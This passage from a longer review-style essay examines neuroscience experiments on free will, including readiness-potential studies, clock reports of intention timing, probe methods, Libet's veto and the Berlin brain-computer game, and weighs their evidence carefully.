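The slow shift can therefore come reliably before movements and still be a poor guide to whether one is coming. The researchers' criticism of the usual comparison applies to the 80 per cent figure from Fried and colleagues, whose classifier also used an earlier stretch of the same trials, and to the prediction of timing by Soon and colleagues. It does not apply to Soon and colleagues' prediction of left or right, because that classifier compared left and right presses at the same time relative to the decision. That result still stands, but it shows only that if a person is going to press a button in seven seconds, brain activity can indicate which button is slightly more likely.

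### How far to trust a failure to predict

Chance-level performance might mean that the early EEG contains nothing specific to a coming movement, or that the classifier missed a signal that was there. Jeay-Bizot and colleagues tried to rule out the second explanation. A neural network did about as well as their classifier. So did a crude method that tests the slow ramp directly by using only the slope of the signal, until just after the press. They found the same pattern in three people in France whose brain activity they had also recorded magnetically. Three more people did a version closer to Libet's, in which they watched for urges and either pressed when they felt one or, on automatic trials, let them pass. The results were again much the same.

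The researchers acknowledge that their findings cannot exclude an early commitment that EEG does not detect, for instance in individual neurons. In *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex*, Noel, Bockbrader and Bertoni (2025) found that neuronal responses in the motor cortex coincided with the felt onset of an intention to move, in actions carried out through a brain-machine interface. But earlier activity elsewhere in the brain could have led to those responses.

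The slideshow experiment shows how much EEG can miss. Participants knew from the start of each trial whether they would have to press. The classifier could partly distinguish the two kinds of trial while the word was on the screen, with individual scores peaking at about 0.65, but soon afterwards it mostly could not. Participants presumably still remembered what to do, so their brains must have held that information in a form the classifier did not detect. The classifier could have missed an early commitment in the same way. The claim that the slow shift is not itself a commitment is safer, because the classifier could clearly detect slow shifts.

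eLife published two reviews with the preprint, which the researchers had not yet revised. Both praised the matched trials. The first reviewer's main objection was that the conclusion depends on accepting that there was no early difference, with only fifteen participants. The average AUC in fact crept above 0.5 somewhat before the last 100 ms (judged by eye, from 0.44 seconds ahead), without reaching statistical significance. The reviewer pointed out that a method can easily detect the large change around a press and still miss a small one earlier. There were also technical worries about how the researchers had processed the EEG, which may have added noise and hidden weak signals.

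The same reviewer noted that a score plotted at 100 ms before the press uses data from 600 to 100 ms before it, so the useful information could be older than it appears on the graph. This objection seems less serious, because a window ending at the press and one ending 100 ms earlier share four-fifths of their data, yet only the later one gives good results. Most of the information the classifier uses must therefore come from the last 100 ms before the press.

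The second reviewer thought the experiment strongly confirmed what earlier work had suggested, but asked what it changes. Manual and automatic trials differ in whether a movement occurs, and the reviewer wanted a comparison between intended and unintended movements. The experiment measures when a coming press first becomes detectable in the EEG, not when the person intended to press or whether the intention had any effect.

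### Choices with something at stake

All these experiments used arbitrary choices, but step 5 of the argument against free will extends their results to deliberate ones. *Neural precursors of decisions that matter* (Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues, 2019) compared the two kinds of choice in the same people.

The researchers looked for participants who were active in their communities and had supported social causes. Participants first rated how much they would like to support each of 50 real charities and campaign groups with $1,000. Some of the groups were on opposite sides of issues such as guns and abortion. Participants then saw two causes side by side and pressed a left or right key. In deliberate blocks, their choice determined which cause might get $1,000. In arbitrary blocks, both causes might get $500 whichever key they pressed. The donations were real, although a lottery decided which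 single trial would lead to the large payment. In both kinds of block, participants were told to press as soon as they had decided. Occasional memory questions made sure that they read the names even when the choice didn't matter.

The behaviour of the 18 people in the analysis confirmed that the two conditions differed as intended. Deliberate choices took 2.33 seconds on average and arbitrary ones 0.99 seconds. When the two causes had similar ratings, deliberate choices took even longer, but arbitrary ones did not.

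In the last half second before the press, arbitrary choices showed a clear RP, while for deliberate choices the voltage did not differ significantly from zero. Over the last second, the voltage sloped significantly downward in 14 of the 18 participants before arbitrary choices and in 5 of the 18 before deliberate ones. The lateralised readiness potential, a later signal that reflects preparation of one hand, was the same in both conditions.

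Maoz and colleagues conclude that the RP is absent before deliberate choices, or at least much weaker. "Much weaker" is the safer conclusion, because their first analysis was inconclusive about whether a small RP remained, and their second gave only moderate evidence that none did. In the second analysis, which measured the voltage from a baseline closer to the press, the data were about three times as likely if there was no RP as if there was one, but five people did show a slope.

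Deliberate choices took longer, but that does not seem to explain the result. The difference in the RP remained when the researchers compared each person's faster deliberate choices with their slower arbitrary ones, which averaged 1.63 and 1.40 seconds. Another possible explanation is that people in arbitrary blocks could choose a key before the names appeared, which they could not do when the names mattered. The researchers saw some extra activity before the names appeared, but only for arbitrary pairs with very different ratings. Participants could not yet have known how different the ratings would be, so this was probably chance.

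Their explanation extends the accumulator model. Two accumulators, one for each key, race to a threshold. In easy deliberate trials, the simulated push towards the higher-rated cause was 0.23 and the push towards the other was 0.06, with noise of 0.08. In the corresponding arbitrary trials, the pushes were almost equal, at 0.24 and 0.21, and the noise was 0.22, so chance mostly determined which accumulator won. The model places the arbitrary race in the SMA, beneath the electrode that records the RP, and the deliberate race somewhere else. SMA activity still drifts in deliberate trials, but it is at no particular level when the movement comes, so averaging produces hardly any ramp. This shows that the result can fit a late-decision account, but it is a weak test because the missing ramp follows from the researchers' choice to give the SMA no threshold in deliberate trials.

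However, Fong, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the neural trajectories of evidence accumulation and motor preparation processes*, cite earlier studies in which the RP was larger before deliberate actions than before arbitrary ones. The effect of deliberation on the RP may depend on the task, and the experiment by Maoz and colleagues, with 18 people, cannot settle the question. As they argue, though, their result puts the burden of proof on anyone who extends the RP findings to choices that matter.

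### Predicting a choice from a person's reasons

In the donation experiment, participants' earlier ratings of the causes predicted their deliberate choices much better than anything from a brain scanner. Participants gave the $1,000 to the cause they had rated higher 99 per cent of the time when the two ratings were very different, and 83 per cent of the time when they were close. The ratings thus provided about 0.92 of a bit of information about an easy deliberate choice, roughly thirty times as much as the early patterns in the scanner provided about a choice between left and right. For arbitrary choices, the ratings were almost useless, with corresponding figures of 54 and 49 per cent.

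The ratings predict the donations because the participants' preferences guided what they did, and nobody would conclude from this that they were less free or that something else had decided for them. If anything, a donation that went against everything a person had said an hour before would look less like their own choice. Predicting a choice early is therefore not enough to show that something other than the person made it. That depends on what the prediction is based on. Nobody knows whether the early brain activity reflects anything the person wanted, and someone choosing between two identical buttons may have had no preference at all.

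This also shows that arbitrary choices are an odd test of free will. They are free of outside influence, as Libet wanted, but they are also unconnected to the person's own values, which people usually appeal to when they hold someone responsible for a choice.

### When free and forced choices share a mechanism

Maoz and colleagues compared free choices made with and without reasons, whereas Fong and colleagues compared free choices with forced ones. In the Fong study, 49 adults saw balloons on a screen and had to collect a colourful range of them for an imaginary party. They could choose either colour if a balloon had two, but had to take the colour shown if it had only one. They made the same movement for every choice, pressing the same key with the same finger as soon as they had decided, and reported the colour only later.

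The researchers looked for two signs that the brain was gathering evidence up to a threshold. The signal should climb faster when people decide faster, and it should reach about the same level just before every response. A positive voltage over the back of the head, which rises in the same way when people judge what they see, had both properties, as did the change in certain rhythms over the motor cortex as the hand got ready. This was true for both free and forced choices, and the researchers found no reliable difference in signal size between them. The RP over the left side of the head also reached a common level, but its slope depended less clearly on speed.

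Even if free and forced choices use the same mechanism, that does not show whether either kind is free. One could argue that free choices are not really free because forced choices are not, but the same reasoning works in reverse. If the balloon choices with two options were free, the forced ones would have to be free too.

The problem is that the shared mechanism leaves out what made one of the choices forced. Officials could count votes in the same way, at the same rate and to the same total, whether an election had two candidates or one. Watching the count would not show whether the voters had a choice. That depends on what would have happened if they had wanted something else. Likewise, a participant who preferred pink to blue could have had pink with a two-coloured balloon, but with a blue balloon the preference would have made no difference.

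The researchers write in Scientific American's *New study shows how the brain weighs evidence to make decisions* that the weighing may be automatic, but that in a free choice the evidence comes from the person's own preferences, goals and experiences. They overstate this when they say that it comes entirely from who the person is, since they also describe the process as noisy, and noise may settle the choice for someone who likes two colours equally. Picking a balloon for a party that will never happen is also closer to an arbitrary choice than to a decision about a career, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether important decisions use the same mechanism.

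A separate mechanism for important decisions would not make them free either. Maoz and colleagues state that other brain activity must come before a deliberate choice even if the readiness potential (RP) does not, because otherwise the mind would be acting without the brain. That activity could also begin before the person is aware of deciding. They did not ask participants when they became aware of their choices, partly because watching a clock can change the RP and partly because they doubted that people can report the moment accurately.

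## How the moment of awareness is measured

Step 2 of the argument against free will treats W as the moment the person becomes aware of the brain's decision. The measured gap between the readiness potential (RP) and awareness is therefore only as reliable as people's reports of where a moving spot was when they felt the urge.

### What a clock report requires

Astronomers had trouble with this kind of timing long before Libet. In 1796 David Kinnebrook, an assistant at the Greenwich observatory, lost his job because his timings of stars crossing a line in the telescope did not match his supervisor's. Friedrich Bessel later showed that even well-trained observers differ by a steady amount. The psychologist Wilhelm Wundt later studied such errors with a moving pointer and a dial, and Libet adapted this clock to time urges. Han, Steinborn and Cao (2026) review what researchers have since learned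 about the clock in *Decoding time from space*.

To give a clock report, a person has to notice an urge, see where the spot is at that moment, remember the position while moving, and report it a little later. There also has to have been an urge to notice. Han and colleagues repeat an example from the philosopher John Searle, in which someone thinking about a hard problem suddenly decides to walk across the room. The walking is voluntary, but no conscious intention came before it. In a clock experiment, this person would still have to name a position on the dial.

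Han and colleagues describe the reported time as a sum:

reported time = actual time of the event + delay before awareness + bias

The delay is always positive. The bias is the net effect of everything else, such as where the person was looking, and it can go in either direction. It can even be large enough that people report a time earlier than the event itself. Researchers can calculate the total error for a tone because they know when it actually occurred, but for an urge they have only the reported time.

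In one experiment by Miller and colleagues, some people judged a tone to be 40 ms earlier than it was, on average, and others up to 33 ms later. Each person's reports also varied from trial to trial, with a standard deviation of about 111 ms. Averaging forty reports, as Libet did, would reduce this random scatter to about 18 ms (111/√40), but not a person's bias towards early or late reports. Group averages in different laboratories range from 166 ms too early to 95 ms too late. When people in Miller's experiment reported when they had decided to press a key, 10 to 15 per cent of the times they gave were after the keypress.

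W also varies with the design of the clock. Ivanof and colleagues found that W moved closer to the keypress when the pointer went faster and when the dial had few markings. A plainer dial seems unlikely to make people decide later, so part of W probably comes from the clock.

Libet corrected W by about 50 ms, the average error his students made when timing a pulse to the hand. Han and colleagues point out that this correction works only if people become aware of an urge with the same delay as a pulse, and nobody can measure the delay for an urge.

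Timing an urge is also an extra task, which may change the urge itself. *On Measuring the Perceived Onsets of Spontaneous Actions* (Lau, Rogers and Passingham, 2006) describes earlier work in which the pre-supplementary motor area (pre-SMA) became more active when people had to estimate when their intentions began. Soon's group used activity in the pre-SMA, among other areas, to predict when people would decide.

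Still, clock reports follow real differences in timing. People report hearing loud sounds earlier than soft ones, which fits other evidence that the brain processes loud sounds faster. In an experiment by Kang and colleagues, people judged which way a cloud of dots was moving and reported when they had made up their minds. They gave earlier times when the direction was easier to see, as expected if people decide once the accumulated evidence reaches a threshold. Clock reports can therefore show that one kind of decision comes earlier than another, even if the reported times are wrong for both.

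### Events after the movement

If people simply read off the time of an urge, nothing that happened afterwards would change the time they reported. William Banks and Eve Isham tested this in *We Infer Rather Than Perceive the Moment We Decided to Act* (2009) by playing a beep between 5 and 60 ms after each response, to make people think they had responded later than they had. The later the beep, the later people placed their decision. At every delay except the shortest, they placed it after their muscles had begun to act.

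In a second experiment, people watched their own hand on a screen, and delaying the picture by 120 ms moved the reported time of their decision 44 ms later. Banks and Isham concluded that people largely infer when they decided from when they seem to have responded. This result is less clear than the first, because the reported time moved by only about a third of the delay. But people could also feel their hand move, so the response may not have seemed 120 ms late to them.

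In *Manipulating the Experienced Onset of Intention after Action Execution* (2007), Lau, Rogers and Passingham applied a magnetic pulse over the pre-SMA, either just after a spontaneous movement or 200 ms later. At both times, the pulse led people to report their intention as earlier and their movement as later. The urge was over before the pulse, so the reports must depend partly on brain activity that follows the movement. The pulse may have changed only people's memory of the urge, but W is itself a report from memory.

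Noel and colleagues measured the timing of intention both with and without movement. Their participant was a man paralysed by a spinal injury, with 96 electrodes in the hand area of his motor cortex. When a computer detected from his brain activity that he was trying to close his hand, it stimulated his forearm muscles and the hand closed. In some blocks of trials the researchers switched off the stimulation, so he intended to move but his hand stayed still. He then judged that his intention came about 800 ms before the movement would have begun, compared with about 600 ms when the hand did move.

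The movement thus seems to have made him report his intention about 200 ms later, closer to the movement itself. He is only one person, but the direction of the shift fits other findings. People also report a keypress as later, and so closer to its effect, when it produces a tone a quarter of a second afterwards. If movements generally shift reported intentions in this way, people become aware of their urges earlier than W suggests.

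### Training, task order and the 2021 meta-analysis

The order of the tasks can affect W too. In experiments by Dominik and colleagues (2017) and Sanford and colleagues (2020), one group first practised reporting when they moved and then reported when they intended to move, while another group did the reverse. The first group placed the intention clearly before the movement, as Libet's students had, but the second group placed both at about the same time.

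The reported times fit two explanations and cannot show which is right. Timing the movement first may teach people to distinguish the intention from the movement, which would make the first group's reports better. Or people who have just spent a session reporting when they moved, and must now report something else, may conclude that the intention is supposed to come earlier.

Practice does not guarantee Libet's numbers either. In *Moderate manipulation to somatosensory feedback does not affect Libet-style intentional action*, Shum, Galang and Brass (2025) had 78 people practise timing the keypress before they timed their intentions. The researchers tested whether numbing a hand in cold water would delay the decision to move it. It made no difference, and W, the reported time of the intention, averaged only 67 to 77 ms before the keypress in every condition. Libet's average was 204 ms before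 the muscle became active. Muscles become active slightly before the key goes down, so the gap between the two results is larger than the difference between these figures.

*A meta-analysis of Libet-style experiments* (Braun, Wessler and Friese, 2021) pooled the published and unpublished experiments in which people freely chose when to make a set movement. The order of events was largely the one Libet had found. However, only six studies had measured the time between the start of the brain activity and W, and the combined estimate of that time was very uncertain. Braun and colleagues call some of Libet's findings more fragile than they had expected, given how much other work rests on them. His two main papers on the subject already had more than 6,800 citations between them.

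More studies would reduce the uncertainty, but pooling them cannot remove a bias that every clock experiment shares. Bigger samples also would not resolve doubts about whether W is when people become aware of a decision the brain made at the start of the RP. If it were, we would expect W to come earlier when the RP starts earlier, but Gavenas and colleagues cite three studies that found no such relation, most recently one by Bredikhin and colleagues (2023). If the two times vary independently, it is hard to see W as delayed awareness of a decision at RP onset, though errors in measuring both times could hide a weak relation.

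### Interrupting people before they move

In *The Timing of the Conscious Intention to Move* (2008), Masao Matsuhashi and Mark Hallett timed intentions without a clock. People moved whenever they liked while tones sounded at random. If they were already preparing to move when a tone came, they had to cancel the movement, and otherwise they ignored the tone.

Matsuhashi and Hallett worked out the time of intention from the movements that still took place, so nobody had to report it. If a tone came several seconds before the movement, when the person did not yet intend to move, the person ignored it and later moved. If it came in the last fraction of a second, the person could no longer stop. If it came between these times, the person already intended to move but could still cancel, so no movement followed. A graph of when the tones came before completed movements therefore has a dip, and the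 early edge of the dip marks when intentions begin. This time, which the researchers called T, was about 1.4 seconds before the movement, far earlier than Libet's W.

The two methods give different times for the intention even when the same people use both. Verbaarschot, Haselager and Farquhar (2016), in *Detecting traces of consciousness in the process of intending to act*, compared them in twelve people. The probe method put the intention two seconds earlier on average, around when the RP began.

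To explain such early times, Matsuhashi and Hallett proposed two thresholds. As preparation for a movement builds up, it first crosses a latent threshold, after which people will recognise an intention if something draws their attention to it. They become aware of the intention unprompted only when the preparation crosses a second, higher threshold. Similarly, someone who gets up from the dinner table while thinking about something else can answer "the salt" at once if a friend asks what they are after. On this model, a probe can reveal the intention once preparation crosses the first threshold, while W marks the time it crosses the second.

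Gavenas and colleagues point out that T assumes people can tell instantly whether they are preparing to move. If the judgement takes 300 ms, people will count an intention that forms during those 300 ms as one they already had when the tone sounded, and T will be 300 ms too early. Correcting an error of this size would still leave T more than a second before the movement. A more serious worry is that being asked by means of a tone whether they are about to move could prompt people to form an intention, or interrupt one.

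### Two probe studies with opposite results

If the RP is preparation that people can become aware of when asked, it should be larger before probes at which they report an intention than before probes at which they do not. In an earlier study, Parés-Pujolràs and colleagues (2019) found this difference, but they had told people to move at once if they were already preparing to move when the probe came. Some of those movements may already have been unstoppable, and an RP precedes an imminent movement whether or not the person is aware of preparing it.

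Gavenas and colleagues designed their experiment to separate these cases. Twenty-four students waited about three seconds on each trial and then pressed the space bar whenever they felt like it. If a tone sounded first, they had to stop, and a second later they said whether they had been preparing to move when it came. The researchers treated presses within 200 ms of the tone as movements the student could no longer stop, and analysed them separately. These presses occurred in about 24 per cent of the trials with a tone. Students answered "yes" in 27 per cent and "no" in 40 per cent, and most of the rest were "unsure".

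Four students showed no visible RP, which left 20 for the EEG analysis. A clear RP came before ordinary presses and before presses that people failed to stop. But in the last 250 ms before the tone, the voltage was the same whether people then said "yes" or "no". The Bayes factor was 0.091, so the data were about eleven times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one. When the researchers deliberately mixed the presses that people failed to stop in with the "yes" trials, an RP appeared before "yes" reports, much as in the earlier study.

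The students were probably not guessing, because they were rarely unsure and "yes" became more likely the longer a trial had lasted. Gavenas and colleagues therefore used simulations to test what the students might have based their answers on. If it was the level of an accumulator when the tone sounded, "yes" trials should have had a larger RP. The result fitted better if it was whether the activity rose or fell in the 200 ms after the tone. In a stochastic accumulator, that change depends mostly on new noise and hardly at all on earlier activity. The students' answers about the moment of the tone would then depend on what happened just after it, the same weakness that Banks and Isham found in clock reports.

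One reason to doubt this explanation is that it predicts a difference in the EEG after the tone that the researchers did not see, possibly because the brain's response to the sound covered it up. The explanation also fails if the RP reflects the input to the accumulator, as Schurger argued in 2018. However, the new data did not show the larger RP before short waits that he had relied on.

Gavenas and colleagues think it more likely that people's answers also draw on some other signal. One candidate is a rhythm of 12 to 20 cycles per second over the motor cortex, which weakens before movements. It was weaker before "yes" than before "no", and the difference was significant in a conventional test (p = 0.004). But the Bayes factor was 0.711, which hardly favours either a difference or no difference.

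A year later, *Action fluency and conscious intention* (Huang, Seghezzi and Haggard, 2026) reported the opposite result for the RP. The 51 participants, all fast touch-typists, each took part in one of two experiments. They had a minute to type as many words as they could from a category such as animals. Sometimes a tone interrupted them between words, and they answered the question "Were you about to type your next word?" If they answered "yes", they then typed the word they had in mind.

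The tone interrupted the typing, so the researchers used each person's usual gaps between words to estimate when the next word would have begun. They then found the point at which people became more likely to say "yes" than "no", which came 1.1 seconds before the estimated start of the word in the first experiment and 1.3 seconds before it in the second. These figures are rough. The 95 per cent interval for the first runs from 0.4 to 1.8 seconds, and both estimates rose to 1.8 seconds or more when the researchers corrected for a bias they found by simulation.

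The second experiment included EEG, with usable recordings from 26 people. A negative shift like the RP was stronger in the last second before "yes" probes than before "no" probes (p = 0.006). There was weaker evidence that the brain had already begun to prepare the hand that would type the first letter.

| | Gavenas and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Pressing one key at any moment | Typing a word that fits a category |
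| Question | Were you preparing to move? | Were you about to type your next word? |
| People in the EEG analysis | 20 | 26 |
| "Yes" reports per person | About 20 | About 45 |
| Zero point for the voltage | 2.5 to 2 seconds earlier | The last 10 ms before the probe |
| Period compared | Last 250 ms before the probe | Last second before the probe |
| RP before "yes" and "no" | No difference | Stronger before "yes" |

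### Why the two studies might disagree

Unstoppable movements are an obvious possible explanation, since they seem to have misled earlier researchers. Huang and colleagues excluded trials in which people typed something other than an answer to the question, often the next word. Such trials made up only 2.4 per cent of responses in the EEG experiment, a tenth of the share that Gavenas and colleagues excluded. Either few probes came very late, or some late ones remained among the "yes" trials.

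The choice of zero point probably matters less than it seems to. EEG measures only changes in voltage, so researchers have to pick a stretch of the recording to count as zero, and a poor choice can create or hide a difference. But Gavenas and colleagues also compared the slope of the voltage over the last second, which does not depend on the zero point, and again found no difference between "yes" and "no" trials. They had fewer "yes" trials, so they could have missed a small effect.

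The timing of Huang's probes is a bigger concern. On average they came only 0.62 seconds after the end of the previous word, so the last second of EEG before a probe often included the end of the previous bout of typing. The researchers report further analyses in which this did not explain the result. On average, "yes" probes also came closer to the estimated next word than "no" probes did, about 1.1 seconds before it compared with 1.4. A signal that grows as the next word approaches would therefore be larger before "yes" probes even if awareness did not depend on it.

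Huang and colleagues also note that the RP averaged over probes was larger than the one before ordinary typing. This is puzzling because probes interrupt preparation at varying stages, which should blur the average and make it smaller. The RP was also strongest further forward on the head than usual. They suggest that the probes tended to catch long gaps between words, when people were searching harder for the next one, and that this search may involve the front of the brain. If so, the signal could partly reflect finding a word rather than preparing to move.

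Differences between the tasks may explain most of the conflict. Someone who has thought of "toad" and is about to type it has settled what to do, which gives them something definite to notice when a tone interrupts them. A student waiting to press a space bar has known all along what to press and has no reason to prefer one moment to another. If the late-decision accounts are right, the student usually has no decision to be aware of a second before the press. Both results could then be correct, and the RP-like signal would accompany awareness only when there is a plan to be aware of. To test this, researchers would have to give the same people both tasks and analyse both sets of recordings in the same way.

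Whatever the RP result means, Huang and colleagues make a good case that people do not infer all their intentions from their actions. Their participants reported an intention and could name its content before typing anything. A few may have thought of the word only after the tone, but this would not explain why "yes" answers became more common as the next word approached.

### Neurons that fire at the reported moment

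The paralysed man in the study by Noel and colleagues used a clock to report when he intended to move, and the researchers compared these times with the firing of neurons in his motor cortex. When he intended to move but his hand stayed still, average firing rose clearly above its usual level 14 ms after the reported moment of intention. This timing is approximate, because the researchers could shift individual reports at random by up to about 120 ms without clearly weakening the result.

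The man's clock reports were too inaccurate to show that motor cortex activity constitutes the awareness of an intention, or even that the two start at the same time. He placed his hand movements about 455 ms too early and the tones that followed them about 512 ms too early. If he placed his intentions too early by a similar amount, the firing began about half a second before he was aware of them. The researchers suggest that his injury or his years of training with the device may have shifted his sense of timing. Nobody knows whether the shift applies to intentions, so the firing may not have coincided with his awareness, even though it coincided with his reports.

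Motor cortex activity also showed signs of the intention earlier. The computer's measure of whether he was trying to close his hand began to differ between intended and unintended movements about 1.1 seconds before the movement, roughly half a second before the reported time of the intention. The neurons that Fried's group recorded in other areas also changed their firing before W. A good deal of relevant activity can therefore come before a sharp rise in firing at the reported moment.

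### What W can date

How much the errors in W matter depends on what researchers compare it with. When people hadn't preplanned their movements, Libet found that the RP began about 350 ms before W. To close that gap, people would have to report their urges 350 ms too late on average. In the studies that Han and colleagues review, people reported sounds at most 95 ms too late on average, about a quarter of the gap. Errors for urges could be larger, but it seems fairly safe to say that the averaged RP usually begins before people notice an urge unprompted.

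The late-decision accounts require a much more precise comparison of times. Schurger and colleagues place the brain's commitment to move at almost exactly their participants' average W, so a bias of 50 ms in either direction would put awareness clearly before or after the commitment. If W in the experiment by Shum and colleagues is accurate, people became aware of their intention only about 70 ms before the keypress, too late to cancel it. The clock therefore cannot show whether people become aware of an intention early enough for the awareness to affect the action.

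Step 2 has a further problem, even if awareness has an exact moment. W marks when people who have been told to watch for an urge notice one. If the two-threshold model is right, they could have recognised an intention a second or more earlier, around the time the RP begins. Libet's order of events would then no longer show that people could not have recognised the intention when the brain activity started. This gives only limited support to the view that people consciously initiate their actions, because an intention that a person would acknowledge if asked, but has not yet noticed, may not be conscious in the sense that step 6 requires.

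## What a conscious intention changes, and what it only explains afterwards

Step 3 of the argument against free will is that an intention does not cause an act if it comes after the brain has decided. If the late-decision accounts are right, this may not apply to a wrist flick, because the brain commits to the movement at about the time people report intending it. *Tracking the emergence of intentions in the human motor cortex*, a talk abstract by Maoz, gives similar evidence. His group could reliably detect a commitment to act from motor cortex neurons about 250 ms before the movement, and participants reported that they were already aware of their decision by then. But events after a movement can shift such reports, so it is still uncertain whether the commitment or the awareness comes first.

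Even if the intention comes late, it might still have an effect, such as stopping a movement that the brain has begun to prepare.

### Libet's veto

Libet thought that urges to act "bubble up" unconsciously and that the conscious will selects which of them go ahead. He remarked that this view fits traditional ethics, since most of the Ten Commandments tell people what not to do.

His case for the veto starts with timing. The corrected W comes about 150 ms before the muscle becomes active. In the last 50 ms, the motor cortex is already activating spinal nerve cells, and the rest of the cortex can no longer intervene. That leaves about 100 ms for a conscious veto.

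Libet's participants sometimes reported feeling an urge to move and suppressing it. He had no recordings of these cases, because the computer saved the EEG only when the muscle became active. In a separate experiment, participants prepared to move at a time set in advance and then vetoed the movement 100 to 200 ms before that time. A large readiness potential (RP) came before the veto, which Libet took as a sign that they had been preparing to act. Mele objects that these participants knew all along that they were not going to move, so they probably never intended to. If he is right, the experiment shows that a large RP can occur without an intention to move.

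The veto may also have unconscious origins. Libet raised this objection himself, and it is serious because he had earlier found that the brain needs about half a second of activity to produce awareness of something. If this applies to vetoes, a veto that a person becomes aware of 100 ms before moving must begin about 600 ms before the movement. That is earlier than the wish it is meant to cancel, and slightly earlier than the average RP began in his spontaneous trials.

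He replied that being aware of a decision is different from which way the decision goes. Unconscious activity might have to occur before the person can be aware of deciding, and might supply considerations for and against, without settling whether the person vetoes. He added that no theory of mind and brain requires that earlier neural activity determine a conscious act of control, and that no experiment had ruled out a veto without unconscious origins.

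This seems to hold the veto to a different standard from the wish to move. When Libet found brain activity before the wish, he concluded that the wish did not start the act. A veto that nothing earlier in the brain determined would also seem to have no basis. Reimer writes in *What does it mean to inhibit an Action?* that many critics objected that the veto implied Cartesian dualism, the view that the mind is separate from the brain and acts on it.

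### Looking for brain activity before a veto

Libet thought a veto might not need prior unconscious activity, and Filevich, Kühn and Haggard (2013) looked for such activity in *There Is No Free Won't*. Deciding not to act produces no behaviour to measure, so they studied brief delays instead. On each trial, a coloured circle told participants to press a key at once, to press it after the shortest possible delay, not to press, or to choose freely between pressing at once and delaying. The instruction to press at once was the most common, and following it could earn a small bonus, which gave people a reason to be ready on every trial.

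The researchers analysed the EEG of thirteen people just before the circle appeared. When people chose freely, the voltage over the top of the head was more negative before fast presses than before delayed ones, but there was no such difference when the circle signalled what to do. The researchers concluded that decisions to hold back may depend on unconscious activity that comes before the choice.

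The evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The study had few participants, and its key statistical test gave p = 0.03. Filevich and colleagues did not ask participants what they had chosen. They counted the faster half of each person's free presses as decisions to act and the slower half as decisions to delay, so some of the slow presses could have been lapses of attention. They reply that the two halves differed by about 600 ms, much more than lapses usually add. They also compared only averages, and did not test how well the early activity predicted a single choice.

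A stronger result would count against Libet's idea of a veto that earlier brain activity does not determine, but it would not support step 3. A veto with unconscious causes can still prevent a movement, just as a storm produced by earlier weather can still flood a town.

### A game against a computer

In 2016 Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues published a more direct test of whether people can stop once the RP has begun. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, a review of their group's research, describes it as a duel between a person and a computer. The ten participants won a point if they pressed a foot button while a light was green and lost one if they pressed it after the light turned red.

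In the first stage, the light turned red at random moments. The researchers used the EEG from this stage to train a classifier to recognise a coming movement. In the second and third stages, the computer turned the light red whenever the classifier predicted a movement.

At first the players beat the computer in about two-thirds of trials, but in the later stages only about one-third. In roughly 20 per cent of the later trials, they pressed the button despite the red light. In another 15 per cent, their calf muscle became active but they stopped before completing the press. In the rest, the light turned red and the player did not move at all. The player may have cancelled a movement early in these trials, or the computer may have raised a false alarm.

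To tell these apart, the researchers programmed the computer to leave the light green in 40 per cent of trials and only record the time of its prediction. The player then went on to press. Many of these predictions came more than 200 ms before the muscle became active. When the light did turn red that early, players hardly ever moved, which suggests that they had cancelled the press.

This is not conclusive, because a false alarm on a silent trial would also look like an early prediction when the player eventually pressed. A rhythm over the motor cortex that weakens before movements provides better evidence. It had weakened in the ambiguous trials of the later stages, but not when the light turned red at random, so at least some of the ambiguous trials were probably real cancellations.

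The researchers put the point of no return, the last moment a person can still cancel a movement, at about 200 ms before the muscle becomes active. After that, players could not avoid starting to move, although they could sometimes stop partway. Matsuhashi and Hallett, who used tones as stop signals, had put the point at about 130 ms. The timing probably varies from trial to trial.

Both figures refer to when the signal came, and a person needs time to see a light or hear a tone before reacting to it. The brain can therefore presumably stop a movement somewhat later than the figures suggest. This matters for the veto because the average W in Libet's experiment was also about 200 ms before the muscle became active. If people could never stop a movement later than that, they would notice most of their urges just as it became too late to cancel them.

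The game is good evidence that a movement does not have to follow once the readiness potential has begun. It does not show that the brain had made no decision at that point, because people can reverse decisions. It also did not test a veto in Libet's sense, because the players stopped when a light turned red, not because they changed their minds.

### Trying to control the build-up itself

People can stop the movement, but they seem to have little control over the RP. In one part of the game, players tried to move unpredictably so that the computer would not catch them, and their RPs stayed the same.

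In *Suppress me if you can*, Schultze-Kraft, Jonany and colleagues (2020) tested whether feedback could help people suppress their readiness potential (RP). Participants pressed a pedal 300 times, whenever they felt like it, and after each press they saw a number that reflected the size of the RP before it. They were asked to find a mental strategy that kept the number low without moving abnormally. The researchers analysed data from 19 people and found no evidence that they could do this. They suggest that the RP may be an involuntary part of voluntary action. Maoz likewise found that people had only a limited ability to steer their motor-cortex activity, even when it would have helped them in a competition.

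This is what the stochastic accumulator model predicts, so it need not be evidence that the brain acts on its own. In that model, the averaged activity rises before a movement whatever the person is thinking, so nobody could avoid the rise and still move in the same way. Similarly, people cannot raise an arm without activating the nerves in it, but that does not make the movement involuntary.

### Stopping without awareness

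The ability to stop an action also does not show that conscious awareness does the stopping. Researchers can test whether it does by giving people stop signals that they cannot consciously see.

Kunde, Reuss and Kiesel (2012), in *Consciousness and cognitive control*, review experiments of this kind. In one by van Gaal and colleagues, people had to respond quickly to a stimulus unless a stop signal followed it. The researchers masked some of the stop signals so that participants did not notice them. Participants still sometimes held back, and when they did respond, they were slower than usual. *The Flexible Nature of Unconscious Cognition* describes a related experiment in which participants had to keep updating which stimulus meant "respond" and which meant "hold back". Unseen "hold back" stimuli still slowed their responses, which is hard to explain as a fixed habit.

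These effects are partial and depend on earlier conscious preparation. Participants had practised with visible signals, knew what the signals meant and intended to obey them, so the hidden signal triggered a kind of control that they had consciously set up.

Awareness also seemed to affect what people did next. They slowed down on the next trial after failing to stop for a visible signal, but not after failing to stop for a hidden one. Perhaps awareness matters less for stopping than for learning from a mistake. However, a visible signal is also stronger, and that alone might make its effect last longer.

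### Plans made in advance

The players in the Berlin game planned beforehand not to press if the light turned red. Psychologists call an if-then plan like this an implementation intention. It has the form "when X happens, I will do Y" and serves a broader goal intention. For example, someone who intends to get more exercise might plan to jog home from work at five o'clock on Monday.

A goal intention alone often does not lead to action. Gollwitzer and Sheeran's *Implementation Intentions* cites a review of health studies in which people acted on their good intentions only 53 per cent of the time. Across 422 studies, differences in people's intentions accounted for 28 per cent of the variation in what they later did. But this correlation does not show that the intentions had any effect, because a person who already runs every week will probably both intend to run next week and do it.

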